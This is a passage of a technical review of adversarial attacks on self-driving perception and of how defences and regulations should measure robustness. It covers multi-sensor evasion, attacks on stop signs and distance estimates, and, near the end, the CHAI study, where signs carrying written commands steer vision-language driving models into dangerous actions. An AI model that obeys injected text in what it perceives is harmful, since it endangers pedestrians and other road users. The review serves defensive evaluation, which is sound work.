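| Ordinary camera | 39.87% | 16.23% | 41% |
| Ordinary and infrared | 53.31% | 20.89% | 39% |

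The infrared backup recovered 20% of the accuracy the ordinary camera lost under noise. It added 13 points on clean images but only 5 under noise, and the combined system kept a slightly smaller share of its own clean accuracy than the ordinary camera did. Infrared therefore improved detection in general but did not make it more resistant to noise. The gain under noise could be small because the replacement rule needs a box from both detectors, so an object that the ordinary camera's detector misses may stay missing.

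Savva and colleagues call the noise an adversarial attack, but they also say it imitates a degraded sensor, which is a better description. Random noise does far less damage than an optimised attack of the same size, such as PGD, so infrared's 20% recovery from noise does not show that it would recover as much from PGD.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* requires the same caution, because the researchers did not optimise their blurs and lens distortions against the five models they tested. They also disturbed only one sensor at a time, so the other always provided correct data.

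Correct radar data did little to compensate for a blurred image. Under the strongest Gaussian blur, the mAP of the CRN detector fell from 47% to 35%, and one depth model's mean error rose from 2.0 to 10.5 metres. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's mAP by less than two points and raised the same depth model's error by only 0.05 metres. The researchers attribute this to the models' relying mainly on the camera. The detectors typically find objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match them, so faulty radar data is fairly harmless, but radar can't compensate when the camera fails.

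The researchers propose continuously estimating each sensor's reliability and giving more weight to the more reliable one, but they have not tested this. A disagreement between camera and radar does not show which of them is wrong, so they suggest comparing both with a prediction from earlier frames.

### Voting across frames

Frames from the same camera can also be used to correct each other, at almost no extra hardware cost. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) combines the results from five to seven consecutive frames in a vote that gives more weight to sharp, high-contrast and unobstructed images.

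Voting across frames works well against brief, independent errors. If a network misreads a sign in 30% of frames at random, a majority vote over seven frames is wrong 13% of the time, but if the error rate is 70%, the vote is wrong 87% of the time. A sticker on a sign appears in every frame, so the errors it causes are unlikely to be independent, and voting may not help.

The complete defence cut the ASR, the share of disturbed images that the system misclassified, from 37.4% to 18.2%. Voting, the last layer, accounts for only 5.4 of those 19.2 percentage points. The earlier layers had already lowered the ASR to 23.6% by simplifying the images, softening the network's probabilities, preferring the more certain of two cameras and checking the cameras against each other. Most of the disturbances were natural ones such as glare, rain and dirt, rather than attacks.

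Joshi and colleagues recommend a voting window longer than the typical disturbance, which lasted 2.8 seconds on average, but their own window covers only about 0.2 seconds. A long window would delay the car's response when a traffic light turns red, because the older frames would still count as votes for green. A car at 36 km/h travels 2 metres in 0.2 seconds and 28 metres in 2.8 seconds.

Software can also use earlier frames only to detect a problem, as AdROD does when a tracked object suddenly disappears. *AD²* (2026) compares cameras as well as frames. Its classifier receives images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments and learns to recognise the inconsistencies that attacks cause.

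### Attackers who target every channel

An attacker who knows about a check can try to make the wrong outputs agree. Klingner and colleagues tested this on their own edge check by adding a term to PGD that rewards matching edges, so the attack tried to ruin both depth and segmentation while keeping them consistent with the image. At strength 8 on KITTI, the check detected 74% of attacks on both tasks and 77% of those that also targeted the check. They suggest that the two aims conflict because changes that make the outputs worse also tend to break the match between edges.

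This result may not hold for a more selective attack. The tested attack was designed to cause as much error as possible across the whole image. Erasing one distant pedestrian from both outputs would change only a few edges, so the average similarity might stay above the threshold.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on another pair of networks:

| Attack | Detector's mAP | Segmentation network's mAP | Consistency score |
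|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| On both networks | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

Rewarding agreement raised the consistency score, but the AUC was still 0.95 at the highest weight tested. As in the edge test, the attack did far more damage than an attacker would need, leaving the detector with 4% of its clean mAP. An attacker who only wanted to hide one object might get a score much closer to 0.91. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed attack could lower the AUC further.

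Defences that combine sensors assume that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) disproved this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by taking a digital model of an ordinary item, such as a traffic cone, and optimising small changes to its shape. The shape affects both the pixels in the camera image and the points that the lidar measures, so one object can go undetected by both sensors.

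In tests on KITTI scenes, these objects had an ASR above 90% against the fusion methods in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Objects optimised against one fusion method also worked against another about 75% of the time. A real vehicle's lidar failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene both sensors missed the objects at 85 to 90% of positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. A consistency check would not detect this attack, because both sensors miss the object.

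Adding radar makes the attack harder but not impossible. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object that combines smooth metal to deflect radar, a coloured patch to fool the camera and reflective material to disturb the lidar. An attacker may not need to target every sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports that the frustum attack, which injects false lidar points, worked against all eight perception methods tested, including some that combine lidar with a camera. A camera image shows an object's direction much better than its distance, so false points along the line of sight to a real vehicle can appear to belong to it. Attacks that use repeating patterns exploit a similar ambiguity in stereo cameras.

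Attackers could also fake an object in several sensors' data at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) added pictures of cars or pedestrians to 400 KITTI images and matching points to the lidar data. The perception system detected the phantom in 85.5% of cases. The test was purely digital, and a real attacker would need to aim an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer at the same place within about a tenth of a second. The study used PointPillars, a detector designed for lidar points, and did not test the false points without the picture, so the result does not show how much the agreement between the sensors contributed.

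The traffic-sign defence was also weaker against an attack designed for it. The attack success rate rose from 18.2% to 26.4%, so the defence prevented 29% of the original errors instead of 51%. Joshi and colleagues do not say how much of the remaining benefit came from voting.

How useful each check is depends on what the attacker can reach. An attacker who can change only the camera's pixels cannot alter the lidar or radar data, so comparing the camera with these sensors is a strong check even if the attacker knows about it. Comparing two tasks on the same image is weaker in principle because one perturbation can target both, although it held up fairly well in the published tests. An attacker who can place an object on the road can affect every sensor and every frame. This attacker must still find a shape and material that defeat the sensor comparison, but voting across frames adds little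 protection if the object fools the system in most of them.

Attackers can also target the alarm. If the car brakes whenever its outputs disagree, an attacker can stop it by causing a disagreement, which is much easier than making every output wrong in the same way.

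## Whether recovered accuracy makes driving safer

Image accuracy reflects how many errors a detector makes, but whether those errors cause a crash depends on when they happen and how the rest of the car responds. Self-driving cars usually have a tracker between the detector and the brakes. This software follows each object from frame to frame and keeps it on the planner's list through short gaps in detection. A hundred missed detections may therefore have no effect on the car, while a few at the wrong moment may make it drive through a junction where it should have stopped.

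### The same missed frames, with different results

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 36 km/h with a camera that records 20 frames per second, so the car moves half a metre per frame. Braking gently, at 3.4 m/s², it needs 14.7 metres to stop. Its tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) give these settings for Baidu's Apollo driving system in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*.

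Without an attack, the detector finds the sign in every frame from 40 metres onwards, which gives it 50 frames before the car has to brake. Three attacks each hide the sign in 20 of those frames, so the detector's recall is 60% in every case:

| Frames in which the sign is missing | Tracker at the braking point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every other frame from 35 metres on | still has the sign | the car stops at the line |
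| All frames from 40 to 30 metres | has had the sign since 28.5 metres | the car stops at the line |
| All frames from 25 metres to the braking point | dropped the sign at 22.5 metres | the car brakes late |

In the last case, the tracker needs four new detections before it resumes tracking the sign at 13.5 metres, so the car stops about a metre past the line. If the attack continues to hide the sign, the car does not brake.

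The recovered share is just as unreliable a guide to safety. Say a defence restores 14 of the 20 hidden frames in the last case, a recovery of 70%, but misses the six just before the braking point. The tracker still drops the sign and the car brakes late. A much weaker defence that restores only the 6th, 12th and 18th hidden frames recovers 15%, but it leaves no gap longer than five frames, so the tracker keeps the sign and the car stops.

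### Attacks on stop signs in a full driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs make a car break traffic rules. They printed attacked signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner, and standard steering and speed control. In the simulation, they randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output to match the measured rates. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs per speed.

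The attacks hid the sign in up to 71% of cases on average, but the car never ran a stop sign. One reason is that the attacks added at most about five percentage points to the miss rate of the detector, YOLOv2, which already missed an unaltered sign 66% of the time. The 71% and 66% are averages over all nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres.

The other reason is that the attacks were weakest near the distance at which the car had to start braking. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90% of frames under one of the attacks. If each miss is independent, the chance of YOLOv3 missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is less than one in a million. Real misses tend to cluster, so random deletion may understate the danger. Ten runs without a violation are also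 consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car. They optimised the patterns only for distances between the farthest point at which the detector can see the sign and the point at which the car must brake. Within this range they gave more weight to small, distant signs, which fill more of the frames during an approach. The average ASR rose moderately, and the violations rose far more:

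| Attack and detector | Speed | ASR, original and redesigned | Violations, original and redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 71%, 88% | 0%, 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 53%, 70% | 0%, 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 53%, 70% | 0%, 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 41%, 62% | 0%, 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 41%, 62% | 0%, 100% |

On YOLOv5, the original RP2 attack has a higher attack success rate (ASR), averaged over all distances, than the redesigned FTE attack, but it caused no violations. Ranking attacks or defences by this average would therefore make the more dangerous case look safer.

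The outcome also depends on software unrelated to vision. In another test at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware.AI's, which drop an object after five missed frames instead of six. When the car could brake at 6 m/s² instead of 3.4, the attack caused no violations with either tracker's settings. A manufacturer could therefore remove the effect of this attack without recovering any accuracy, though the redesigned attack still succeeded in at least 90% of these runs.

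The harmless result for stop signs does not extend to pedestrians. Without any redesign, an existing attack that hides a person with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in 80% of simulated runs at 35 mph with YOLOv3, and in all of them with YOLOv2.

### Attacks on commercial cars

Commercial cars add another layer between the detector and the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, tested four recent car models from popular brands. They printed stop signs and speed limit signs with three published attacks, each optimised on two public detectors, and drove the cars towards the signs on the roof of a car park. The attacks had fooled other research models in 52% of cases on average.

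Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two hid the stop sign from one particular car every time. One of these used an attack with a reported transfer rate of 19%, while the attack with the highest reported rate, 90%, fooled none of the cars. Success against research models therefore poorly predicted which attack would work on a given car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported consistent success against a commercial system, but the newer tests show that such a result reveals little about other models.

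One likely cause of the failures is the way these systems store signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory and cleared it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the approach, whereas a single false detection is enough to create a false sign.

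For example, suppose an approach gives the car ten independent chances to recognise a sign:

| Attack | Success at each chance | Success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a real sign | 90% | 35% |
| Hides a real sign, with a defence | 80% | 11% |
| Creates a false sign | 10% | 65% |
| Creates a false sign, with a defence | 5% | 40% |

The first defence prevents two thirds of the successful attacks despite barely changing the detector's score, while the second prevents only about 40% of the attacks even though it halves the detector's errors. For a car with this kind of memory, a defence that recovers hidden signs but adds even a few phantom ones could make driving worse. When Wang and colleagues used a measure that accounts for the memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from between 50 and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to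 the model.

These tests do not show that the other cars are secure. Three failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%. The cars drove at only 5 mph, so an approach from 50 metres lasted about 22 seconds. That gave the system far more chances to see the sign than it would have in traffic. The researchers had no access to the cars' networks and recorded only what the dashboard displayed, which does not show whether the car would have stopped.

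### Defences on OpenPilot's distance estimates

Few studies test defences on software that people drive with. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests them on OpenPilot, an open-source system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. The researchers altered the vehicle ahead in recorded road videos and compared OpenPilot's estimates of the distance to that vehicle with and without the alteration. These are the average errors under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack on distance estimates in the study. A positive error means that the vehicle seems too far away.

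| Defence | Error, 0 to 20 m | Recovered share, 0 to 20 m | Error, 60 to 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | | 8.5 m |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 26% | 2.2 m |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.0 m | 85% | −21.3 m |
| Adversarial training on several attacks | 5.8 m | 83% | 1.5 m |
| Repair by a diffusion model | 5.0 m | 86% | −3.8 m |

Three defences would meet a 75% target at close range, but random resizing makes a vehicle 70 metres away appear to be 49 metres away. Adversarial training has a similar weakness that this table does not show. Under plain random noise, the original network's average error for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away was only 0.14 metres, but the retrained network placed them 43 metres too close. On a motorway, that error could make the car brake for a vehicle that poses no danger.

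A car can still crash when a defence recovers 83% of the accuracy lost to an attack. Suppose the car drives at 36 km/h towards a stationary vehicle and plans to brake at 3.4 m/s² when the vehicle seems 14.7 metres away. If the vehicle always seems 5.8 metres farther away than it is, the car starts braking at 8.9 metres and hits it at about 23 km/h. Without the defence, it would hit at 36 km/h. The defence usefully removes about 60% of the impact energy, but an accuracy target would not distinguish this crash from a case where the car stops in time.

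The published errors may also understate the error that remains after a defence. They are signed, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training on images from a fixed set of attacked frames instead of attacking each retrained network anew. The diffusion repair took one to two seconds per image, during which the car would travel 10 to 20 metres. The videos were recordings, so the car could not respond to its own errors, and the study has no driving results.

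A defence can make detection worse. In stop-sign tests, a YOLOv8 detector trained on images from the RP2 attack scored an mAP of 41% under the FGSM attack, compared with 73% for the original detector.

### Models that turn images into actions

With a model that maps images directly to driving commands, there may be no mAP to recover, so the evaluation has to measure the driving itself. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, did this for two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. They used CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for every violation:

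| Violation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.5 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.6 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.7 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.8 |

A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

The attacks changed only the camera images. One simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. Another added faint perturbations designed to cause detections of objects that weren't there, and a third imitated coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 0.13 with blur in every frame, and 36 with blur in one frame out of eleven, about twice a second. The model has no conventional tracker to compensate for bad frames, so a few of them can be enough to cause a collision.

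Attacking more frames did not always do more damage. With the smaller perturbation limit, ghost objects lowered Transfuser's score to 23 when they appeared in every frame and to 1 when they appeared in every fourth frame. Interfuser improved under some attacks. It scored 74 on the clean route, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and 100 with mild interference in every fourth frame. These reversals may be due to chance, since the scores come from a single route, where a small change in timing can decide whether the car meets another vehicle. A recovered share would be meaningless for Interfuser here, since the attack caused no loss.

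The driving score also combines different kinds of failure. Under continuous blur, Transfuser completed 65% of the route with penalties equivalent to about twelve collisions with vehicles. Under continuous strong interference, it completed 0.3% of the route and committed no violations. Both scores are close to zero, but a car that hardly moves is much less dangerous than one that keeps hitting things. A recovery target for such a model should set separate limits for collisions, traffic violations and failure to finish, averaged over many routes.

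Interfuser's driving score generally fell less than Transfuser's. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to Interfuser's safety controller, which restricts the actions the model may take. This kind of defence can prevent a crash without correcting what the model perceives. The researchers' own defence, the classifier that compares cameras and frames, made no errors on the test images, but they had trained it on the same three attacks. They did not connect it to the car's controls, so it recovered none of the driving score.

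### Signs that give the car orders

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, add another problem because an attacker can give them written commands. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested DriveLM, a system that shows a model images from six cameras, asks it a series of questions about the scene, and has it choose an action such as braking or turning left. The attackers place a sign in view with a short command on it. They know the system's instructions but not the model's internals, and search for the wording and colours that most often produce the action they want.

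The signs succeeded in 81.8% of tests with GPT-4o, and in 81.9% on images not used in the search. With InternVL2.5, an open model, they succeeded in 54.7%. The models sometimes chose the attacker's action without any sign, GPT-4o in 6% of cases and InternVL in 29%, so the attack added 76 and 25 percentage points. The wording of the signs mattered most. When the attackers wanted the car to proceed, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 66% of the time with GPT-4o, and the best colours raised this to 84%.

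In one example, DriveLM recognised pedestrians on the crossing and chose to brake. With the sign in view, it still recognised them but turned left, explaining that this followed the traffic signals. An object detector could have found every pedestrian and scored a perfect mAP, so there would have been no lost accuracy to recover.

The usual defences are poorly suited to this attack. The sign is ordinary, legible text, which purifiers are not designed to remove, and training on faint perturbations does not prepare the model for it. Deleting all text from the image would also delete the text on real signs, such as "road closed". Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering out injected commands and training the model further, but did not test either.

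A recovery target would have to count decisions instead of detections. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate is 81.8% against a baseline of 6.2%, so recovering 75% of the damage would mean lowering the rate to 25.1%. The test would also need real signs that the car must obey, so that a model could not pass by ignoring all text.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a car on the road. DriveLM made decisions from individual images and did not drive. Tests using a small robot car and printed signs also evaluated separate photographs. In those tests, GPT-4o gave the dangerous command in 88 to 93% of cases, compared with 4% without a sign. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

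### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail (adversarial examples). The article sets no figure for an appropriate level, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

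But Article 15 does not apply directly to ordinary cars. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, and Section B of the Act's Annex I lists the laws on this type approval. Article 2(2), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from most of the Act, including Article 15. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules under the type-approval laws. A binding requirement for cars to resist adversarial attacks would therefore have to come from those rules.

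The European Parliament (2026) adopted these amendments in June, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. They also postponed the high-risk rules for many products to 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this date applies to products in Section A of the annex, so it is not a deadline for type-approved cars.

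UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, to assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type, and to test their measures. A manufacturer could include adversarial patches in this assessment, but the regulation sets no minimum score for the car's perception. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets requirements for the driving itself, such as avoiding collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid, and relies on Regulation 155 for protection against cyberattacks. The UN's newer rules for automated driving in general centre on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Audits, tests and monitoring on the road support the safety case.

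Technical standards give more detail on methods. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, describes how developers can derive safety requirements for an AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, and what evidence they should collect. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of assessment methods, and Part 2 gives a methodology based on formal methods, which use mathematical proof. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GuardAI selected these two parts from 886 standards as the most relevant to its work. The review lists the European version of Part 1 as optional under the AI Act and not harmonised, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a system complies.

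None of these rules or standards sets a numerical threshold for accuracy under attack. Research projects choose the figures in use.

### Whether the law should set a number

Without a numerical requirement, a manufacturer can choose a weak attack, report a high recovery and call the result appropriate. A fixed test would let an authority compare cars and reject the worst. Vehicle law already sets numerical limits for related functions. For example, UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking, sets maximum impact speeds for tests with vehicles and pedestrians.

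A threshold for perception accuracy would be hard to justify. The same FTE attack led to violations in 0%, 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker and the brakes, so no single detection score separates safe cars from unsafe ones. Models that map images to actions may have no detection score. A fixed list of attacks would also soon be out of date, and manufacturers could tune their defences to it. The purifiers that failed once researchers attacked the whole system had been tuned in this way.

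A limit on driving outcomes avoids the first two problems. An authority could require the car to stop for a pedestrian, or to stay below a given impact speed, while an independent team attacks the complete system with methods that the authority updates regularly. The same test would apply to cars with a separate detector and cars with a single network, and better tracking, braking or sensors could improve a car's result. The test would also have to include drives with no real obstacle, so that a car that brakes for nonexistent obstacles cannot pass.

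The drawback of driving tests is the number required. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1% of attacked approaches, a manufacturer needs 299 successful approaches in a row for each attack in each situation. It would have to run most of these in simulation, then check the simulation against real cars. Image scores are much easier to obtain, and they help explain why a car failed and compare defences during development, but the published driving tests don't justify approving a car on image scores alone.
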